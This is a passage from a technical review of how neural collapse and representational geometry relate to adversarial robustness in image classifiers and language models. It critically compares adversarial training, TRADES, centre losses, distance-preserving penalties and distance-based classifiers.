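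Scale is less of a problem for the unevenness results, because unevenness is one distance divided by another, so the scale cancels. Cross-entropy representations moved less evenly than those from either label-free method. This is consistent with a map that is flat around the images and steep further away. It doesn't show that cross-entropy networks are easier to fool, because an attacker may not be able to reach the steep regions.

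When van der Merwe and colleagues reused the networks on other datasets, those whose representations moved further under noise tended to be more accurate. A score that rewards large and even movements under noise had a correlation of 0.75 with accuracy on those datasets. We would expect this if contraction discards differences that the original labels don't need but a new task does.

### Robust training with and without collapse

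Adversarial training makes networks robust but doesn't prevent collapse, which is evidence against collapse causing fragility. Su and colleagues also trained their VGG network and ResNet18 adversarially, until both classified every clean and perturbed training image correctly. The representations of clean and perturbed images each formed a simplex, and the two simplices coincided. The perturbed images were more spread out around their class averages than the clean ones.

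Adversarial training still minimises cross-entropy, so E and Wojtowytsch's averaging argument also applies to the perturbed images. A flexible enough network should collapse clean images of cats and their perturbed copies to a single point.

TRADES gave a different result. Its loss is

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(\bar x)\big),$$

where f gives the predicted probabilities, $\bar x$ is a perturbed copy of x, and KL measures how much the two predictions differ. Su and colleagues set β to 6. Both terms fell towards zero during training, but the within-class variability remained roughly ten times as large as under adversarial training, and the class averages didn't approach a simplex. The KL term compares each image only with its own copy, so it asks for a flat map around each cat without asking two cats to agree. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first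 term is ordinary cross-entropy and should still draw the cats together.

Collapse and robustness therefore appear in every combination, as the table shows for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Images | Collapse | Robust to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Training | Yes | No |
| Ordinary | Test | No | No |
| Adversarial training | Training | Yes | Yes |
| TRADES | Training | About ten times weaker | Yes |

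Networks can be robust with or without collapse. The results for CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, followed the same pattern. Local steepness fits the results better than collapse does. Yang and colleagues found that both robust training methods made networks far less steep around test images than ordinary training did.

The robustness in the table applies mostly to the training images. On perturbed test images, both kinds of robust network were less than 40% accurate, and the simplex disappeared.

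### Test images, harder data and wrong labels

Hui and colleagues had found that networks collapse on their training images but not on test images. Su and colleagues confirmed this and found that collapse on test images was even weaker after robust training.

Part of the gap reflects classification errors. Suppose a network places every test image exactly on one of the ten corners of a simplex, but puts 8% of each class on the wrong corners, spread evenly among them. Variation within classes then makes up 17% of the total variance. If 60% land on the wrong corners, the figure is 89%. So if test images fail to collapse, the classes may be diffuse, the network may be making mistakes, or both. Only diffuse classes would mean that the network preserves more of the original distances.

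Networks seem to collapse sooner on easier data. In Rupa's experiments, a ResNet-20 collapsed after 110 epochs on handwritten digits and after 660 on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The later collapse may reflect the training schedule more than the data, because the learning rate dropped for the second time at epoch 650. By Rupa's count, epoch 110 comes before the switch to squared error, so the network apparently collapsed on the digits under cross-entropy alone.

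The number of classes may matter too. CIFAR-100 was the exception in the experiments of Parker and colleagues, but it also has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

Direct evidence on label noise is missing. Zhou and colleagues only conjecture that losses designed for noisy labels also lead to collapse. If a network fits a wrong label, however, a boundary must lie close to some images. Suppose a cat mislabelled as a dog lies 0.5 from a correctly labelled cat. If the network fits both labels, its prediction must change somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the two images is within 0.25 of a boundary. This applies to any loss with which a network can reach zero training error.

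### Vision transformers and language models

Súkeník and colleagues proved that collapse is optimal for deep transformers with weight decay, but there are few measurements of it in trained vision transformers. Zhao and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and AdamW. With Adam and AdamW, the misalignment between weights and class averages first fell and then rose as they increased the weight decay. They call these results preliminary. They included every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so some networks may have been far from the terminal phase. The best test accuracy was 83.67%.

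Language models also train with cross-entropy, but their classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMo-1B, a small language model, has 50,304 possible tokens but only 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, so a simplex with one corner per token can't fit. A second obstacle is that the same token can follow contexts that call for different predictions.

Suppose "cat" follows context A 90% of the time and "dog" 10%, while each follows context B half the time. The loss is lowest when the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by log 9 ≈ 2.2 in A and the two scores are equal in B. If the model gave both contexts the same representation, it would have to make the same prediction for both. With equally common contexts, the best shared prediction would be 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", which would raise the average loss from 0.51 to 0.61. In image classification, all photographs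 labelled "cat" have the same target, so giving them the same representation doesn't raise the loss.

The increase of 0.10 is the mutual information between the token and its context, which measures how much knowing the context reduces our uncertainty about whether the token is "cat" or "dog". For categories of two tokens, Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the spread of the representations within a category must be at least proportional to this mutual information.

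Abrahao measured hidden states in 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In 13 of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was among contexts with the same next token. In GPT-2 XL, the share was 69%. The share showed no consistent trend with model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and it barely changed when Abrahao counted about 25,000 different tokens instead of about 500.

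The theorem doesn't fully explain that variance. Across categories, the spread between the averages of different tokens followed the mutual information closely, but the total variance didn't. Much of the variation within a token could come from something else.

These models also developed differently from image classifiers. In the Pythia models, differences between broad categories of tokens rose to 15% to 21% of the variance within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5% to 7% by mid-training. In four of the six model sizes, the share later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

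Abrahao also warns against the common practice of testing for a simplex with the mean cosine between pairs of class averages. If the averages are equally far from their centre, this mean is always −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For example, if four averages sit at the corners of a square, each has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the others. The mean is −1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron. Abrahao relied on this measurement in an earlier version of the work. Su and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the absolute gaps between each cosine and the simplex value, which gives 0.44 for the square and 0 for the tetrahedron.

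Language models can have both flat and steep regions without collapse. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer for pairs of prompts. They changed one prompt's state gradually into the other's, ran the remaining layers at each step, and measured how far the final hidden state moved. When the two prompts called for different next words, the final state hardly moved at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly moved again. For pairs with similar meanings in a small model, it moved at a nearly constant rate.

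They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights showed almost no jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found a similar pattern along lines between photographs.

As with the photographs, a straight line can miss a closer boundary in another direction. Janiak and colleagues also changed hidden states directly, which someone who can only type a prompt can't do. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so they have no equivalent of a 0.031 change per pixel. The study compared trained models only with less trained or untrained versions of the same models, so its results can't separate the effect of cross-entropy from that of learning to predict text.

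## Experiments that change the geometry on purpose

A direct way to test whether distorted distances cause fragility is to change the distances and measure robustness. Beshkov and colleagues stop a network from squeezing its classes, while others squeeze the classes much harder than cross-entropy does, and both report more robust networks. If squeezing caused fragility, the second approach should make networks less robust.

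### Preserving distances within classes

Beshkov and colleagues add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \alpha L_{CE} + \beta\,\frac{1}{N^2}\,\big\|G\odot D_{\mathcal M} - G\odot D_{\Phi}\big\|_F^2.$$

N is the number of inputs in a training batch, $D_{\mathcal M}$ is the distance matrix of the inputs, and $D_\Phi$ is the distance matrix of their representations in the last hidden layer. The mask G is 1 for pairs from the same class and 0 for all other pairs, so multiplying by it entry by entry removes the between-class distances from both matrices. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the masked matrices, divided by N², and β sets its weight.

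If a layer moves the cats from 0 and 1 to 0.9 and 1, and the dogs from 3 and 4 to 3 and 3.1, both within-class distances shrink from 1 to 0.1. Each distance appears twice in the matrix, so the penalty is 4 × 0.9² / 16 ≈ 0.20. With β = 10, this adds 2.0 to the loss, far more than the cross-entropy of 0.13 for a prediction made with 88% confidence. With β = 0.001, it adds 0.0002. The network can still push the classes apart, because moving the points to 0, 1, 13 and 14 adds no penalty.

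The penalty compares pairs of images, so it does nothing when the batch contains only one, as Beshkov and colleagues point out. In a batch of N images from C equally common classes, on average a fraction (1 − 1/N)/C of the matrix entries compare two different images of the same class. For ten classes, that is 5% with two images and 9.9% with a hundred. The penalty's average strength therefore hardly changes beyond a few dozen images, although it varies more between batches when they are small. The number of classes matters more. With 100 classes the fraction is about 1%, so the same β would give a penalty roughly ten times weaker than with ten classes.

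The networks for handwritten digits had four tanh layers of 100 neurons and were trained for five epochs in batches of 100. For CIFAR-10, the final classification layer of a pretrained VGG13 was removed and three layers of 1,000 neurons were added, and only the added layers were trained. One network was trained for each value of β. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, including the digit results from the 2022 preprint.

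| β | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2025 version | 96.64% | 97.14% | 96.79% | 97.01% | 96.93% | 95.17% |
| Digits, 2022 preprint | 97.01% | 96.88% | 96.86% | 96.65% | 95.88% | 88.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 2025 version | 84.79% | 85.93% | 86.75% | 85.45% | 79.28% | 25.42% |

A small penalty seems to improve accuracy on the digits by half a point. But the two versions describe the same network and training, and their results differ by 0.37 points without any penalty and by seven points at β = 10. The two-point gain on CIFAR-10 is larger, though it also comes from single runs.

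Accuracy under FGSM rose with β on both datasets. Beshkov and colleagues call the improvement "stark", but they show it only as curves, for step sizes from 0.01 to 1. In the preprint, they also attacked the digit networks with ten PGD steps and a limit of 0.5 per pixel, and found a similar improvement. In the published version, they leave out PGD, add CIFAR-10 and say that the digit results are not competitive with the state of the art.

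Part of each curve covers attacks that no classifier could withstand. The two closest digits with different labels differ by at most 0.737 in any pixel, so no classifier can reliably label both correctly if an attack can change each pixel by more than about 0.37. The β = 10 network on CIFAR-10 already misclassifies three quarters of the clean images, so attacks can't lower its accuracy much further.

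A bigger concern is that the paper's derivation includes the distance penalty in the gradient that FGSM follows, which can change the direction of the attack. Suppose the cross-entropy gradient at one pixel is 0.3 and the penalty's gradient is −0.05. With β = 1 the sum is 0.25, and the attack raises the pixel as it should. With β = 10 the sum is −0.2, and the attack lowers the pixel, which reduces the cross-entropy. If the experiments used this combined gradient, the attack would get weaker as β grew, even if the network became no more robust. Repeating the test with the cross-entropy gradient alone would show whether the network did become more robust.

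For CIFAR-10, the paper doesn't specify whether the preserved distances are between pixels or between VGG13's outputs. If they are between outputs, the penalty constrains only the added layers, and VGG13 can still amplify a small pixel change before it reaches them. If they are between pixels, the three added layers have to undo VGG13's changes to those distances, which might explain the collapse in accuracy at β = 10. VGG13 is unchanged in both cases, so the argument from a small Lipschitz constant doesn't cover the whole path from pixels to label.

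The penalty worked most clearly on toy data. It kept the distances within each of the two linked rings almost unchanged. Beshkov and colleagues also sampled 1,600 points from a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and divided it into cylindrical segments that served as classes. They stacked several networks, with a coarser or finer division of the torus at each level, set β to 10 and put all the points in one batch. Every level classified more than 99% of the points correctly. The gradient with respect to the input was largest around the cuts, which they take as evidence that the map is isometric everywhere except near decision boundaries.

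On a torus the classes touch, so the network has to separate points that are arbitrarily close together on either side of a cut. This makes a steep strip unavoidable. Cat and dog images in standard datasets have a gap between them, so the torus can't show how close the steep strip would come to a photograph.

The experiments also lack a control for scale. Preserving distances both stops the classes from collapsing and fixes the overall size of the representations, which cross-entropy would otherwise keep increasing. Training with a penalty on size alone would show whether the distances themselves matter.

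*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019) used a penalty that pulled the similarities between a network's representations of images towards similarities learned from recorded brain activity, rather than matching pixel distances. The median perturbation needed to change a prediction rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 per pixel, and from 0.09 to 0.13 in Euclidean distance. The gain is consistent, but 0.0034 is only about a ninth of the usual limit of 0.031.

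### Pulling each class to a fixed point

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that cross-entropy keeps pushing representations outwards, which leaves the training images thinly spread. Robust training needs many examples, so they want to raise the sample density, the number of training images in a small region of representation space divided by the region's volume.

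They also argue that under softmax, the density around an image depends on how many images share both its label and its most likely wrong class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, so each such combination has fewer than two images on average, compared with about 1,300 per class.

Their replacement, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, is half the squared distance to a fixed centre:

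$$L_{MMC} = \tfrac12\,\|h - \mu^*_y\|^2.$$

One approach is to choose the class centres before training, giving them all the same length and making the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. With ten classes, the centres form the same simplex as in neural collapse. Within a class, the representations of images with the same loss lie on a sphere around the centre, and the sphere's area shrinks quickly as the loss falls. In 64 dimensions, halving the radius divides the area by 2⁶³.

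The complaint about softmax is compatible with neural collapse, because cross-entropy moves representations outwards while tightening each class relative to the overall scale. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation limits the outward movement, and that the squared radius grows only logarithmically as the loss falls. The density of clean images also doesn't measure where perturbed images land, which is what robustness depends on.

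On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 trained with the new loss had 92.7% clean accuracy, about the same as with cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues adapted their attacks to the new loss. Under fifty PGD steps with a limit of 0.031 per pixel, accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy. Randomly placed centres gave 18.4%, which they took as a sign that density helps even when the classes are not optimally spaced. One caution is that in a separate test, using an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, accuracy dropped from 57% to 37% as they let the attack use more samples per step.

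*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke this defence, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% and eliminating the gain from the centre loss alone. Although the classes were tight and evenly spaced, small changes to an image could still move its representation to another centre, which is also how attacks defeat an ordinary collapsed network.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, go further still. They insert a small linear layer before the classifier and add a strong penalty on the squared length of its output z:

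$$L = L_{CE} + \gamma\|z\|^2.$$

This is the penalty from the example of two cats in a plane, but much stronger. On CIFAR-10, the spread within classes fell from about 0.03 to about 10⁻¹³, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.50% to 94.98%. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, as estimated by the DeepFool attack, was 1.3% of the image's length for the baseline, 59% with the penalty, and 73% with a narrower layer.

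The last figure is too large to be right. Suppose two correctly classified images from different classes have the same length n. Pixel values aren't negative, so the angle between the images is at most 90 degrees and they are at most 1.41n apart. Their distances to the boundary can't add up to more than that, so the average is at most 0.71n. Subtracting the average pixel value, as many training recipes do, allows some angles above 90 degrees, but the angle between a typical pair would still be close to 90. Most images also have a much closer neighbour in another class.

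DeepFool could easily overestimate robustness here. It treats the network as linear around the image, moves to the point where the correct class's lead would reach zero, and repeats until the label changes. For example, if the feature is tanh(5x), with a dog at x = 1 and the boundary at 0, the feature's value at the dog is almost 1 and its slope is 0.0009. DeepFool's first step is then about 1,100 long, although a step of 1 would be enough. A network that collapses its classes this tightly may be just as flat around its images. Across all the networks, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli found a correlation of at least 0.97 between class separation and measured robustness, but flatness could produce that correlation without any real gain in robustness.

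Their theoretical argument is that confining representations near the origin makes the network Lipschitz continuous, but a bounded output doesn't imply a bounded slope. For example, tanh(100x) stays between −1 and 1 but has a slope of 100 at zero. Shrinking all the representations also doesn't, by itself, move the decision boundary.

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, use a loss that makes each class compact, pushes representations away from the final classifier's boundaries, and draws each class's cluster of noisy images towards its cluster of clean ones. They prove that compactness alone or separation alone allows trivial solutions. For example, sending every image to one point makes all the classes perfectly compact but impossible to tell apart.

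They also prove that training with Gaussian noise reduces the curvature of the loss around the inputs, and that lower curvature makes representations more stable under this noise. Networks trained this way did much better than their baselines on images with randomly hidden patches or lower resolution. This is evidence that they handle accidental damage better, but not that they resist attacks.

### Setting the ratio layer by layer

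Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, control how far the classes separate at every layer. They train the layers one at a time, freezing each before they start on the next. Each layer's loss combines cross-entropy, computed through a fixed random classifier, with

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right|,$$

where $d_F$ is the squared distance between images of different classes and $d_B$ the squared distance between images of the same class. Their formula adds up the distances, but they describe α as a ratio of averages. That reading makes more sense with ten classes, because different-class pairs outnumber same-class pairs by about nine to one.

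The target ratio α is slightly above 1, and was 1.1 in an experiment on the digits 0 and 1. If both classes are equally spread out, a ratio of 1.1 means that the squared distance between the class centres is a tenth of the average squared distance between two images of the same class. In a fully collapsed network, the ratio is infinite. Ren and colleagues describe their method as promoting compact classes, but the penalty also applies when the ratio is too high, so it keeps the network far from collapse. In that respect, the method is closer to that of Beshkov and colleagues than to the centre loss.

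Ren and colleagues trained their main networks, which had three hidden layers of 1,000 tanh neurons, on handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. These networks were about as accurate as an ordinarily trained one. Under both FGSM and Gaussian noise, they were more robust than the ordinary network, and their accuracy fell more slowly in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones. The variance of their representations also fell off in two stages, like the two exponents that later work found in the mouse visual cortex.

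Ren and colleagues found deeper layers more robust, whereas Su and colleagues found early layers more robust. The difference in training may explain this. Su and colleagues trained all the layers together, so only the final output had to separate the classes. Ren and colleagues gave each layer its own classification loss, and each layer starts from classes that the layer below has already partly separated.

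These results don't isolate the effect of geometry. The new network differs from the ordinary one in its loss, its layer-by-layer training and its fixed random classifiers. Training layer by layer with cross-entropy alone would be the natural control. FGSM is also a weak test, and the perturbations are smaller than they look because Ren and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1. The perturbation of 0.15 in one of their illustrations is 0.075 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

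### Classifying by distance

Some researchers change only how the network assigns a class from its last representation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the usual final layer with one that picks the class whose centre is nearest to the representation. In its first experiment, an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 with this layer kept high accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that defeated the usual layer.

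Wang's explanation is that a perturbation changes the usual scores by a larger fraction than it changes the distances. In a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the angle between an image's representation and the weights of a wrong class averages 90 degrees, which makes the score close to zero, so even a small change to it is large in relative terms. But if a wrong class's score doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while the correct class's score is 10, the prediction stays the same. Wang notes that the effect on the overall prediction is an open question.

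There is a more basic difficulty. For any set of fixed centres,

$$-\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = 2\mu_c\cdot h - \|\mu_c\|^2 - \|h\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so choosing the nearest centre is equivalent to using a linear classifier with weights $2\mu_c$ and constants $-\|\mu_c\|^2$, and the boundaries are still flat. If a distance-based layer is more robust, it must be because training produced different representations or better-placed boundaries, or because the attack worked less well on the new scores. The centre loss results make the last possibility hard to dismiss.

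Adding a plain distance-based layer to an adversarially trained model improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.6%, measured with a single attack. The plain version failed on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Wang attributes this to the layer's limited ability to tell classes apart. Wang therefore built a hybrid whose centres mix a running average for each class with the average of the images in the current batch that the usual classifier assigns to that class. The table shows the hybrid's effect on four adversarially trained models. Attacks may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on the CIFAR datasets and half that on ImageNet.

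| Model | Clean accuracy, usual layer | Clean accuracy, hybrid | Robust accuracy, usual layer | Robust accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-ranked model | 93.7% | 91.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, least robust model tested | 85.3% | 82.8% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100, top-ranked model | 73.6% | 73.6% | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet, top-ranked model | 78.5% | 78.0% | 58.3% | 60.6% |

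The hybrid's predictions depend on the other images in the batch and can change abruptly when the usual classifier's prediction changes, so gradient attacks don't work well on it directly. Wang instead attacked two substitutes, the usual classifier and a smoothed version of the hybrid, and tested the resulting images on the hybrid. Wang also ran the Square attack, which needs no gradients. These tests are careful, but the comparison still favours the hybrid, because a gradient attack can target the usual classifier directly. That difference could account for gains of one or two points.

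### Lead and slope together

Opposite interventions can both appear to help, as in the example of the four points on a line. Preserving distances within classes sends the points to 0, 1, 13 and 14, while contracting the classes sends them to 0.9, 1, 3 and 3.1. In the first case, the cat at input 1 ends up 6 away from the midpoint between the classes, and the slope among the cats is 1. In the second, it ends up 1 away, and the slope is 0.1. Distance divided by slope is 6 in the first case and 10 in the second, compared with 1 for the original points, so the cat looks much safer in both.

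But if we join the points with straight lines, the boundary stays at input 2 in both cases, so the cat at 1 is still 1 away from it. Both interventions increased the ratio of the lead to the slope at the data, but the boundary's position depended on the slope in the gap between the classes.

A large gap between classes can even hide a loss of robustness. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning*, study linear maps followed by a nearest-neighbour classifier, where the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Suppose x is the image, its nearest neighbour in its own class is a, and its nearest neighbour in another class is b. If the map is L, the distance from x to the boundary between a and b is

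$$\frac{\|L(x-b)\|^2 - \|L(x-a)\|^2}{2\,\|L^\top L(a-b)\|}.$$

The numerator measures the gap between the classes after the map, and the denominator measures how quickly a change to the input can close it. For example, suppose x is at (0, 0), a is at (−1, 0) and b is at (3, 0.1). If L changes nothing, the numerator is about 8 and the boundary is 1 away from x. If L stretches the second coordinate by a factor of 100, the numerator rises to 108, but the boundary is now 0.054 away. The stretched coordinate separates the classes well, but it also lets an attacker cross the boundary with a small change to the input.

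Yang, Guo and colleagues keep the usual penalty on small gaps in representation space and add a penalty on short distances to the nearest adversarial example in input space. A deep network has no exact formula for that distance, so adversarial training has to search for the examples.

### How the interventions compare with adversarial training

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists adversarial training among the few defences that still help when attackers adapt to them. In Wang's table, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model, which was trained this way, classifies 93.7% of clean images and 74.1% of attacked ones correctly with the usual final layer. Wang tested a quarter of the test images with 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100, and estimates that this raises the results by about half a percentage point. Training the model took a lot of compute,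 more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

None of the geometric methods comes close to this when trained without adversarial examples. Accuracy with the centre loss fell below 0.5% at the same limit, and the others were tested with FGSM, DeepFool, random noise or an attack that may not suit the new scores. Most of the reliable gains come from combining geometric methods with adversarial training, and those gains are small. Pang and colleagues, for instance, raised accuracy under fifty PGD steps from 53.9% to 55.0% by adding their centre loss to adversarial training, though their attacks had overestimated the robustness of the loss on its own.

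Adversarial training also changes the geometry, though without setting a target for it. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, 45 of them with one of three single-step attacks at five strengths. In a three-dimensional embedding of the penultimate layer, they divided the distance an attack moves an image's representation by the typical distance between two clean images. This ratio was no larger for any adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one.

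They also report that the defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and stability. The networks trained on what they call the maximum-norm attack lost the least accuracy under their own attack, but their representations moved the most. This is mostly because the maximum-norm attack is a much easier test than FGSM. It divides the gradient by its largest entry, while FGSM takes the sign of each entry. For the gradient (0.3, −0.02, 0.001) and a limit of 0.1, the maximum-norm attack changes the three pixels by 0.1, −0.007 and 0.0003, while FGSM changes each of them by the full 0.1.

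When all the networks faced FGSM at the highest strength, the two rankings agreed.

| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| Maximum-norm attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Training on the weaker attack reduced movement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much. A representation can become considerably more stable while most of the attacked images still cross the boundary.
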